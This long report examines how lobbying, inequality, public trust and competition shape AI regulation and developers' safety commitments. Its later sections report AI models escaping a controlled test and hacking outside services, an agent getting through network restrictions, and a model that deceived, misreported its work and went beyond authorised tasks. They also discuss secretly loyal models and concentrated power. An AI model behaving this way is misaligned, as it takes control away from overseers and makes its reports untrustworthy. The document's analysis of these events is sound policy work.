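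Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department sued over it, and the state replaced the law before any court had ruled. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said it had removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

This is the best example here of a law becoming weaker under pressure from a company. But the Justice Department was also applying pressure, and a state has more to fear from the federal government than from xAI. Colorado's legislators may also have decided that parts of the original law were unworkable. The order of events fits all three explanations.

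In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill, SB 5, despite industry opposition. The tech trade group CCIA had opposed it at a hearing in March 2026 and asked him in May to veto it, arguing that it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment".

### Capture, persuasion or a split industry?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or lawmaker serves the industry it is meant to control. If AI companies had captured Congress, it would probably have passed the ban on state laws that they wanted, particularly since the president wanted one too. Capture is more plausible in the decision on chip sales to China, which a few officials could make after private conversations with one executive. Even there, the administration may have believed that the sales were good for the country.

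Companies may also persuade legislators because their arguments have merit. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to some online-safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He argued that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, agreed that a federal law could bring consistency, but he wanted it to match the strongest protections in any state.

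Butler's proposal offers a way to test whether AI companies mainly want one set of rules or fewer rules. Companies that want one set should be willing to accept a strict national law, while those that want fewer rules will support only a weak one. CCIA's figures are less helpful. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on its assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

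The election record is most consistent with a split industry. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White says that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The split gives supporters of regulation a rich ally, which they lack in most industries. A legislator whom Leading the Future attacks can hope for help from Public First.

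That help depends on very few people. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, as Sledge notes, though such a gift may free other donors' money for that purpose. If Anthropic changed its mind about regulation, much of the funding on that side could disappear. A legislator who wanted a rule that Anthropic and OpenAI both opposed could not expect either network to defend her.

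Competition between AI companies therefore limits their power over legislation, but only on subjects where they disagree. On other subjects the public has to limit that power, as it did in the votes on data centres, with no company of comparable size on its side.

### Company money and private fortunes

Krugman's warning about AI in an unequal country concerns personal fortunes, but much of the money spent to influence AI laws comes from companies. Greater equality among citizens would therefore reduce only some of that spending.

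| Source of money | Amount | Does it require very rich individuals? |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $5.8 million | No |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | About $40 million | No |
| Andreessen and Horowitz's political giving in the 2026 cycle | $116 million | Yes |
| Musk's spending on the 2026 elections | More than $445 million | Yes |

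The figure for Andreessen and Horowitz comes from *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). That figure and the one for Musk both include money given for reasons other than AI. Musk's figure is about 77 times what the three companies spent on lobbying in their record quarter.

If wealth were spread evenly and millions of households owned equal shares in Nvidia, the company could still hire the same lobbyists, its chief executive could still telephone the president, and Anthropic could still make its gifts. But nobody could write a personal cheque for $25 million to Leading the Future, as Andreessen and Horowitz each did. Reducing inequality would therefore greatly reduce election spending by individuals but have little effect on lobbying. Companies could also replace some of the missing donations with their own money. Meta already funds super PACs in Texas and California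 that aim to shape AI policy there.

Political spending by the very rich has achieved little so far, at least in public contests. Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and they lost nearly every statewide race. New York, which Schechtl names as one of the most unequal states in wealth, still passed the RAISE Act. Laws like this one show that an unequal place can regulate AI when enough voters want it to. But inequality may still have an effect, since a more equal New York might have passed a stricter law or passed one earlier.

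Almost all of this evidence comes from one country over two years, during which inequality hardly changed. To isolate the effect of inequality, researchers would need to compare what the same companies achieve in more equal places. The European Union is the obvious candidate, because the big American AI companies lobby there too and most member states have lower Gini coefficients than the United States. But many European countries also limit political donations, so if the companies had less influence in Europe, either lower inequality or these limits could explain it.

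## Does low trust in institutions weaken resistance to concentrated power, or strengthen it?

A law on AI restrains a company only if people believe the regulator's warnings, officials carry out court rulings, and voters punish leaders who ignore them. The conditions argument is that all of this is harder in a country where few people trust institutions. But people who completely trust a company or a president see no need for a check on either. Distrust could therefore help create checks on power while making existing ones easier to destroy.

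In her book *In Praise of Skepticism*, the political scientist Pippa Norris (2022) asks whether institutions deserve the trust people have in them. She counts an institution as trustworthy if it is competent, honest and impartial. In her view, it is credulous to trust a corrupt government and cynical to distrust an honest one. She recommends scepticism, which means basing trust on an institution's record and on the safeguards against dishonesty. She thinks people commonly underestimate the risks of trusting too much. If she is right, low trust is sometimes a sign that the public is well informed.

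### How distrust could weaken checks on power

Distrust could make people ignore a warning they ought to believe. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI company has made its models secretly loyal to its founder, and then a regulator announces that it has. She thinks the regulator would accuse 80% of guilty companies and 10% of innocent ones. Out of 1,000 such companies, it would accuse 40 of the 50 guilty ones and 95 of the 950 innocent ones. So 40 of its 135 accusations would be correct, and she should now put the chance of guilt at about 30%. If she thinks the regulator is so political that it would accuse 60% of innocent companies, it would make 570 false accusations alongside the same 40 correct ones, and she should put the chance of guilt at only about 7%.

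But a distrustful citizen is also harder to reassure. If the regulator cleared the company, her estimate would fall from 5% to about 2.6%, compared with 1.2% for someone who trusted the regulator. Distrust makes people change their minds less in either direction, so its effect depends on what they believed before.

Low trust in the federal government has evidently not stopped many Americans from taking the dangers of AI seriously. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. In it, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, although President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

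Distrust of other people could do more damage than distrust of institutions. Suppose all 100 officials in a ministry privately oppose an unlawful order, but each will refuse only if she expects at least 60 colleagues to refuse too. All of them refuse if they expect 80 refusals, but none do if they expect 40. Each then sees the others obey, which seems to confirm that they support the order. People deciding whether to join a strike or a protest face the same problem.

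Leaders can also turn distrust against the institutions that restrain them. In Gultasli's interview, *Professor Stokes*, the political scientist Susan Stokes describes how leaders "trash talk" democracy. They tell people that the courts or the election authority are corrupt, useless and expensive, so that few people object when the leaders weaken these institutions. Attacking institutions seems less likely to backfire than insulting the opposition party, which can make its supporters angry enough to vote. In Mexico, Stokes found that President López Obrador's criticism of the courts and the election authority somewhat persuaded even supporters of opposition parties, who did not rally to defend the institutions.

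A campaign to discredit an institution probably works best when people are already suspicious of it. But distrust can also result from an attack on checks on power, as well as help the attack succeed. If a survey finds low trust in the courts just before a president defies them, his own campaign against them may have caused it.

### Votes against the establishment

Voters who distrust institutions may choose a leader who promises to sweep them aside. Some of the best evidence comes from Europe's financial crisis. Unemployment in the European Union rose from 7% in 2007 to 11% in 2013, and it rose much more in some regions than in others. *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017) compared voting in 226 regions and found that anti-establishment parties, including the far right in Hungary and the radical left in Spain, gained most where unemployment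 had risen most. The rise in unemployment predicted the votes better than the level of unemployment did.

Something else could have caused both the job losses and the votes, so the researchers used the size of each region's construction industry before the crisis to predict how much its unemployment would rise. Regions that had built a lot of houses lost many jobs when the boom ended, largely for reasons unrelated to later election campaigns. Each extra percentage point of predicted unemployment was associated with a vote share 2 to 4 points higher for anti-establishment parties. Regions with large construction industries may have differed in other ways, but the researchers found no sign that immigration or education explained the result.

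In the regions where employment fell most, people lost confidence in their national parliament, the European Parliament and the courts, but not in the police. Their trust in other people fell less, if at all.

We can't conclude from this that distrust caused the votes. Algan and colleagues argue that the crisis caused both, so distrust can't count as an independent cause of populism. If so, restoring trust in parliament would do little to win back voters who had lost their jobs. The distrust may also have economic causes that predate the crisis. Foster and Frieden's *Crisis of Trust* (2017) found, in more than 600,000 survey responses, that better-educated and more skilled Europeans trusted government more, which suggests that inequality contributes to distrust.

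Voting against the establishment doesn't always mean voting against checks on power either, because a party can attack the establishment for being too soft on monopolies. The conditions argument holds only if the leader goes on to weaken courts and regulators. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), an essay by the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, explains how this could help AI companies. Populist leaders often treat independent regulators as obstacles to decisive action, while large technology companies can see them as obstacles to growth. A president who weakens an antitrust agency because his voters dislike bureaucrats also weakens a check on companies those voters may dislike just as much.

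Fortunato's argument is about incentives, and he doesn't measure how often this happens. But it shows why it matters whom people distrust, because voters could greatly benefit a company without trusting it.

### Trust during the pandemic

COVID-19 forced nearly every government to ask its citizens for help at about the same time, so the pandemic is an unusually large test of whether trust matters in an emergency.

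Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied infections in 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021. They adjusted each country's infection rate for factors such as national income, altitude and season, then tested 28 conditions that governments might be able to change, one at a time, to see which were associated with lower infection rates. Because 28 tests at the usual 5% level would produce one or two false positives on average by chance alone, they accepted only results with a P-value below 0.0018.

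Trust in government and trust in other people both passed this test. The researchers calculated what would have happened if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, assuming that trust was the cause. Infections worldwide would have been 12.9% lower with more trust in government (95% uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%) and 40.3% lower with more trust in other people (24.3% to 51.4%). By contrast, countries with high scores for pandemic preparedness had no fewer infections than others.

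The study gives less support to the part of the conditions argument about inequality. Income inequality had no significant association with infections, and neither did populism or the quality of a country's democracy. But people trusted one another less in unequal countries, so inequality might have done some harm indirectly.

Treating trust as the cause requires a large assumption. The researchers tested each condition separately, so the apparent effect of trust could come from something that goes with it, such as honest administration. They also compared whole countries, so we can't tell whether the people who trusted their neighbours were the ones who avoided infection. They say they did not design the study to identify causes.

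Two other studies have similar findings. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, studied deaths in mainly advanced countries and found that both kinds of trust were associated with better results. He found little sign that authoritarian governments did better than high-trust societies. He also found that deaths in the first part of the pandemic were higher where wealth inequality was greater. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* reports lower mortality where people had more trust in others, using surveys from 2002 to 2018. These surveys predate the pandemic, so the response to the virus can't have affected people's answers.

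How much this matters for AI depends on what people would have to do. Fighting a virus requires millions of people to follow government instructions, but preventing a takeover may require them to disobey, and trusting the government would make that harder if the government was behind the takeover. Trust in other people helps in both cases, because people who strike or wear masks for the common good rely on others to do the same. It was also more strongly associated with low infection rates than trust in government was.

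A government that people distrust can sometimes work through people they trust. During the Ebola epidemic in west Africa, officials in Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households daily and look for infected people. Bollyky and colleagues say that rebuilding trust in the response helped end the epidemic. People might similarly listen to a warning about AI from a union or a church when they would ignore it from a government minister. But local leaders can recognise a fever more easily than a secret loyalty in an AI model, so they would still depend on experts who were allowed to inspect the model.

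### Why trust is high in some autocracies

People in China, Vietnam and Tajikistan report exceptionally high trust in their governments, yet power in all three countries is highly concentrated. This suggests that trust in government does not protect a country from concentrated power.

Norris (2022), in *Trust in Government Redux*, compared surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021 with expert ratings of how well countries were governed. In the 43 countries with free expression and independent media, people trusted their institutions more where the experts thought those institutions worked better. In the 35 countries without them, she found no such link, and people in the more autocratic countries reported more trust.

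One reason may be fear. Someone who distrusts the ruling party has little to gain from telling an interviewer. Researchers can partly get around this with a list experiment. They give half the respondents, chosen at random, four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four statements plus "I trust the president". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% of people trust the president, although no individual has revealed an opinion. If 85% say they trust him when interviewers ask directly, about 25 percentage points of that are probably insincere. Norris cites list experiments suggesting that direct questions often considerably exaggerate support for leaders in repressive countries.

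Other people in these countries may sincerely trust a bad government because the state controls the news. Some may also value order and economic growth more than elections. Chinese and Vietnamese citizens have seen their economies grow quickly, and at least some who say they trust their government probably mean it.

Norris calls unjustified trust "credulous". A review of her book, also called *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), objects to the word because people are hardly gullible for accepting the only information they can get when the state controls all the media and punishes doubt. The reviewer also notes that dividing countries into two groups hides large differences within each group. Both points are reasonable, but when trust is compared across countries, a high score may still mean either that institutions are good or that people cannot find out how bad they are.

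Norris found that in free countries with less educated populations, trust was, if anything, lower where government was more effective. People may need both an open press and the skills to judge what it reports before their trust reflects how well government performs.

AI could make this problem worse. An AI company or government that controlled the systems people used for news and advice could increase trust in itself while becoming less trustworthy. Rising trust would then be a result of concentrated power, which is the opposite of what the conditions argument implies. A researcher who treated trust as a protection would wrongly conclude that the country was becoming safer as it lost its checks on power.

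Low trust in the people in charge also hasn't prevented resistance in the United States. Stokes says protests and the courts have been major obstacles to autocracy during President Trump's second term. Many protesters presumably distrust the president. But they would find it much harder to achieve anything if they also expected judges to side with him and officials to ignore any judge who didn't.

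### Distrust of companies and distrust of government

People who say they distrust "institutions" may want very different things from AI policy. Someone who distrusts AI companies might want a strong regulator, while someone who distrusts the government might fear that regulator more than the companies.

| Whom people trust | Whom they would probably let control AI | How power could still become concentrated |
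|---|---|---|
| AI companies and the government | Companies, with light supervision by officials | Companies and officials make deals that nobody examines |
| Only the government | A powerful regulator or a state-owned developer | A president uses AI against the opposition |
| Only AI companies | Companies that regulate themselves | One company grows too powerful for the state to restrain |
| Neither | Nobody, unless outsiders can inspect and overrule them | A leader wins votes by attacking both, or people stop resisting because they think everyone is corrupt |

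Each combination leaves a way for power to become concentrated. Distrust of both is the hardest to judge, because it could lead people to demand several independent checks or to give up on all of them. Which they do probably depends on whether they can think of any institution that would take their side.

Many Americans belong in the last row. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Those figures add up to 126%, so at least 26% lacked confidence in both. The true share is probably higher, and would be about 40% if the two opinions were unrelated.

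Confidence in the government to regulate AI depends heavily on who is in office. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans lacked it. In 2026, under Donald Trump, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans did. Confidence in companies changed less. The share of Democrats who lacked it rose from 59% to 65%, and the share of Republicans fell from 60% to 53%.

Partisan distrust is useful for resisting concentrated power because it gives any government many suspicious opponents. But the government's own supporters are the least suspicious, and that is dangerous. If a president began to use AI against his opponents, the voters he most needed to keep would be the most inclined to believe he had a good reason.

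### Do distrustful people support regulation?

Distrust doesn't seem to leave AI regulators without public support. Americans have low confidence in the government, yet Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% want more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and only 12% want less.

In the Navigator poll, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans want more regulation. By coincidence, the same percentages of each party in Pew's survey lack confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Democrats are more likely than Republicans both to want more regulation and to lack confidence in the government. Unless opinion changed a lot between the two surveys, at least about a third of Americans must hold both views.

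People can doubt that the government will regulate AI effectively and still want it to, because their doubt may be a complaint that it has not tried. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, nearly two-thirds of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Weingarten, 2026, *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows*).

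Distrust of companies seems to be part of the explanation. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that distrust of the big technology companies crosses party lines. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, nearly seven in ten, including 61% of Republicans, thought the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. A Democratic nurse who uses AI at work told the newspaper that companies asked to regulate themselves mostly do so in their own interest.

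These polls are good evidence that distrust doesn't destroy support for regulation in general, but weaker evidence that people would defend a particular regulator. Defending a real agency is harder than telling a pollster that AI needs more rules, because the agency might delay a product people like or make an embarrassing mistake, and its opponents would be quick to call it corrupt. Americans also care more about inflation and the economy than about AI.

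Distrust may also leave supporters of regulation without anyone to vote for. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a majority disapproved of the president's handling of AI, but the Democrats had only a small advantage, and many people trusted neither party or were unsure. Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. Such experts could examine a company's models and report their findings, but they could not fine the company or close it down, so people would still have to trust a court or an agency to act on the report.

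### Trust in AI systems

Trusting an AI system is also different from trusting the people who build or regulate it. Someone might rely on a chatbot for medical advice while believing that the company behind it is greedy and the ministry that supervises it is useless.

*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark and Romania. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes tended to trust their national parliament, compared with 25% of Romanians. This gap did not carry over to AI. In a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, Romanians trusted AI slightly more than Danes did, at 4.1 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale. They also rated the safeguards around AI higher, at 4.2 against 3.7.

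The comparison between Denmark and Romania shows that a country's trust in parliament is not enough to predict its trust in AI. But two countries can't establish a general rule, and the Romanian sample contained more graduates than the Danish one. The survey also ran from November 2024 to January 2025, before many current AI systems existed.

People's views about how AI is governed may matter more than their general faith in politicians, which is much less closely related to trust in AI. In the KPMG and Melbourne data from all countries, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was confidence in its developers and the rules that apply to it. The standardised coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.11 for knowing about AI and feeling able to use it.

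This could become dangerous in a country where people trust AI but not their government. They might prefer an AI system's decision to a judge's because they think the judge takes bribes. They would then willingly give unelected power to whoever controlled the system. No survey cited here has tested whether Romanians or anyone else would do this.

Americans seem less likely to do so at present. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% trusted AI little or not at all, although 63% had used it. In June, 52% told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. But people can come to depend on a technology they dislike, and distrusting AI protects them from its owners only if they can still get a job, a loan or the news without using it.

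### What opposition to data centres achieves

Opposition to AI data centres is the clearest case in which large numbers of people have acted rather than only answered polls. In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in nearly every ballot measure on the subject, despite the money and political connections of the companies that wanted to build them.

About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres in the country, and even more oppose them in their own community, according to the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the same poll by iDNES.cz, says that 76% of Democrats and about half of Republicans oppose new data centres nationally. Most supporters of both parties object to one in their own area. Data centres became an important issue in close races in Ohio and Michigan, where some Republican candidates distanced themselves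 from the Trump administration's support for them.

This shows that a distrustful country can still organise, but not that distrust was the reason. In the Georgia poll, 61% opposed more data centres, and their main concerns were the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity use. Someone who fully trusted both the company and the government might still not want a huge building next door that raises their electricity bill. Democrats were more likely to be opposed (79%) than Republicans (47%), which would fit a link with distrust of the present government, but Democrats also tend to worry more about the environment.

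Local opponents of a data centre have advantages that campaigns against concentrated power usually lack. They can see the building, they know which meeting will decide its future, and they need to persuade only their neighbours. A secret loyalty in an AI model is invisible and affects everyone a little, and no public meeting decides whether to allow it. People who have stopped a data centre may therefore be no better than anyone else at stopping a company from gaining control over a government.

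Stopping a data centre may also do little to limit the company that wanted it. If 20 towns refuse and the next one agrees, the company has lost only time and some money. A statewide pause would have more effect, as long as the company could not build in another state or abroad.

Even a national halt to construction could either reduce or increase concentration. Suppose the leading company owns 60 units of computing capacity and its rivals own 40. A halt would keep the leader's share at 60%. Without a halt, that share would rise to 73% if the leader added 100 units and its rivals added 20, but fall to 36% if the leader added 20 and its rivals added 100. Since three companies already control most of the world's AI computing capacity, a general halt might protect them from new competitors.

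A halt would slow the growth of AI as a whole, but the extra time would be useful only if legislators used it to write laws about who may control the systems. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and a halt may appeal to them.

Communities could ask for more than a smaller building or a quieter cooling system. One Georgia voter told the Journal-Constitution that he supported data centres if regulation protected the community. A state that controlled access to its electricity grid could in principle require independent audits of a company's models before connecting its data centre, or require that a share of the capacity go to smaller developers and universities. Local opposition to data centres would then help limit the power of the companies that own them. But a state afraid of losing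 the investment may settle for lower electricity bills.

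## Does economic pressure override AI safety, and does inequality add to that pressure?

A state that needs investment may let a company build a data centre without asking for safety audits. According to the conditions argument, such choices are more common in unequal countries, but whether this is true depends on where the economic pressure comes from.

Companies compete for customers and capital, and can lose both if they delay a model to test it further. Governments want growth, tax revenue and an advantage over other countries, so they hesitate to slow an industry that could bring all three. People who struggle to pay the rent may not want to give up any growth, and the jobs and income that come with it, to avoid a danger that might never arrive.

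Only the pressure on households clearly depends on inequality. AI companies would still compete for customers in a country where everyone earned the same. Pension funds that invest ordinary workers' savings also seek good returns, and the government of an equal country could still fear falling behind a foreign rival. Inequality could add to the pressure on companies and governments only indirectly, for example by giving the owners of AI companies more influence over the government.

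### How competition makes developers careless

On average, the experts in the Delphi survey rated competitive dynamics the most severe risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain how competition can lead to disaster even if every competitor wants to avoid it.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

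Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, µ is also 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have a reason to cut safety.

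Both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches a level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. At that point, a team that cut further would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With *n* teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ is less than *en*. Otherwise, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

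| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 20% |

Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous. Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk because losing to a rival matters less. A higher µ means that differences in capability do more to decide the race, which reduces the risk because teams gain less by skipping precautions.

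The race can become more dangerous when rivals know each other's capabilities. If the two enemies in the example had this knowledge, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival would cut its precautions to stay ahead.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues contains no citizens, voters or governments, and therefore no social inequality. It also treats a working AI as a success no matter who owns it. They suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would make the race safer in their model but could leave one organisation with the kind of power described in the direct-risk argument.

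Suppose we added a regulator that could force both teams to keep a safety level of at least 0.9. The chance of disaster would fall to 10%. Each team would still win half the time, but its average payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45 because the winner's AI would be more likely to work. Even selfish developers can therefore have a reason to ask for rules that bind all of them. If inequality or distrust kept a country from having such a regulator, the race would be more dangerous even though the teams themselves were no different.

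Real competition is less stark than this theoretical race, because companies release many AI models instead of racing to a single finish, and they can lose customers if a model harms its users. But the theoretical race shows why one company's good intentions may not be enough. Anthropic gave the same reason for changing its best-known safety promise.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

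Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise.

In the introduction to the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blames a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up.

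Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) gave another reason in a post published the same day: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

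Some safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve alone. The post cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would provide such help as the dangers became clearer, but it wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth instead.

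Anthropic's explanation therefore combines competition between companies, pressure from governments and technical difficulty. Anthropic does not mention insecure or unequal households. Companies can describe their own motives flatteringly, though, and blaming careless rivals is more comfortable than admitting they want the revenue. Anthropic's other public statements are at least consistent with the policy. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

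The company still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it needs time to match them. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when economic pressure would be greatest.

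The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic can reply that withdrawing a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it under pressure. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, so dropping it for fear of the expense removes most of its value.

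Anthropic says it developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to comply with its old policy, and that it could introduce this level of protection at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Competition didn't stop companies from taking these precautions, but Anthropic would not promise to take much more expensive ones on its own.

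### What made OpenAI pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow work on an upcoming model, Astra, because it might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its models over concerns about cyberattacks.

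OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and the company held back its largest planned training run for longer.

OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

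Before the hack, OpenAI had not monitored all the training and other work in which its models used tools. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months, and how the company noticed only after the hack. The cost of monitoring may have been one reason for the gap, but OpenAI may also have underestimated what its models would do. If cost was the reason, economic pressure had weakened safety long before anyone had to decide whether to pause.

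The pause was also limited. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the company's critical level for cyber capability and announced that OpenAI would release it soon, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

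Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had to stop again in September, after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. The company stopped the training run and temporarily halted training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. It later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

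OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that safety always involves "a trade-off".

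The trade-off was real here because the new model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, which is what customers pay for. But customers also don't want a model that lies to them about its work, so we can't tell how much of the decision was meant to protect the public and how much to protect the product.

The same problem affects the August and September pauses. A company whose models hack other companies risks lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so pausing can be good for business as well as safety. The pauses show that OpenAI would accept delays after its systems had visibly escaped its control, but not that it would accept them because of a danger nobody outside the company could see.

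Anthropic also paused some training late that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". His objection is that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and outsiders may not know whether it used the time well.

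### Anthropic's delay without an incident

The best evidence that economic pressure does not always override AI safety came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that Amodei called the decision proactive and said it was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one.

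UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving the models' abilities to working on safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others.

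How much a six-week delay hurts Anthropic's competitive position depends on how close its rivals are. If the company had a three-month lead, for example, the delay would use up almost half of it. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time.

Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time only 11 days earlier, raising $81.3 billion. New shareholders may make a company less willing to delay its next product, but a company that has just raised so much can also afford a delay more easily than one that needs next month's revenue to pay for its chips. We may therefore learn little from Anthropic's choice about what a financially weaker company would do.

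Amodei says that his company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short run, but says that at other times it does not. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about the sacrifices than the compromises, because companies usually announce a pause but may never disclose that they shortened a test to meet a deadline.

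Competition can favour safety. Amodei says he has asked people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" works best when a practice is cheap or attracts good staff. It is less likely to persuade a rival to wait for months, because the rival would lose customers as well as time.

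### Calls for a slower pace

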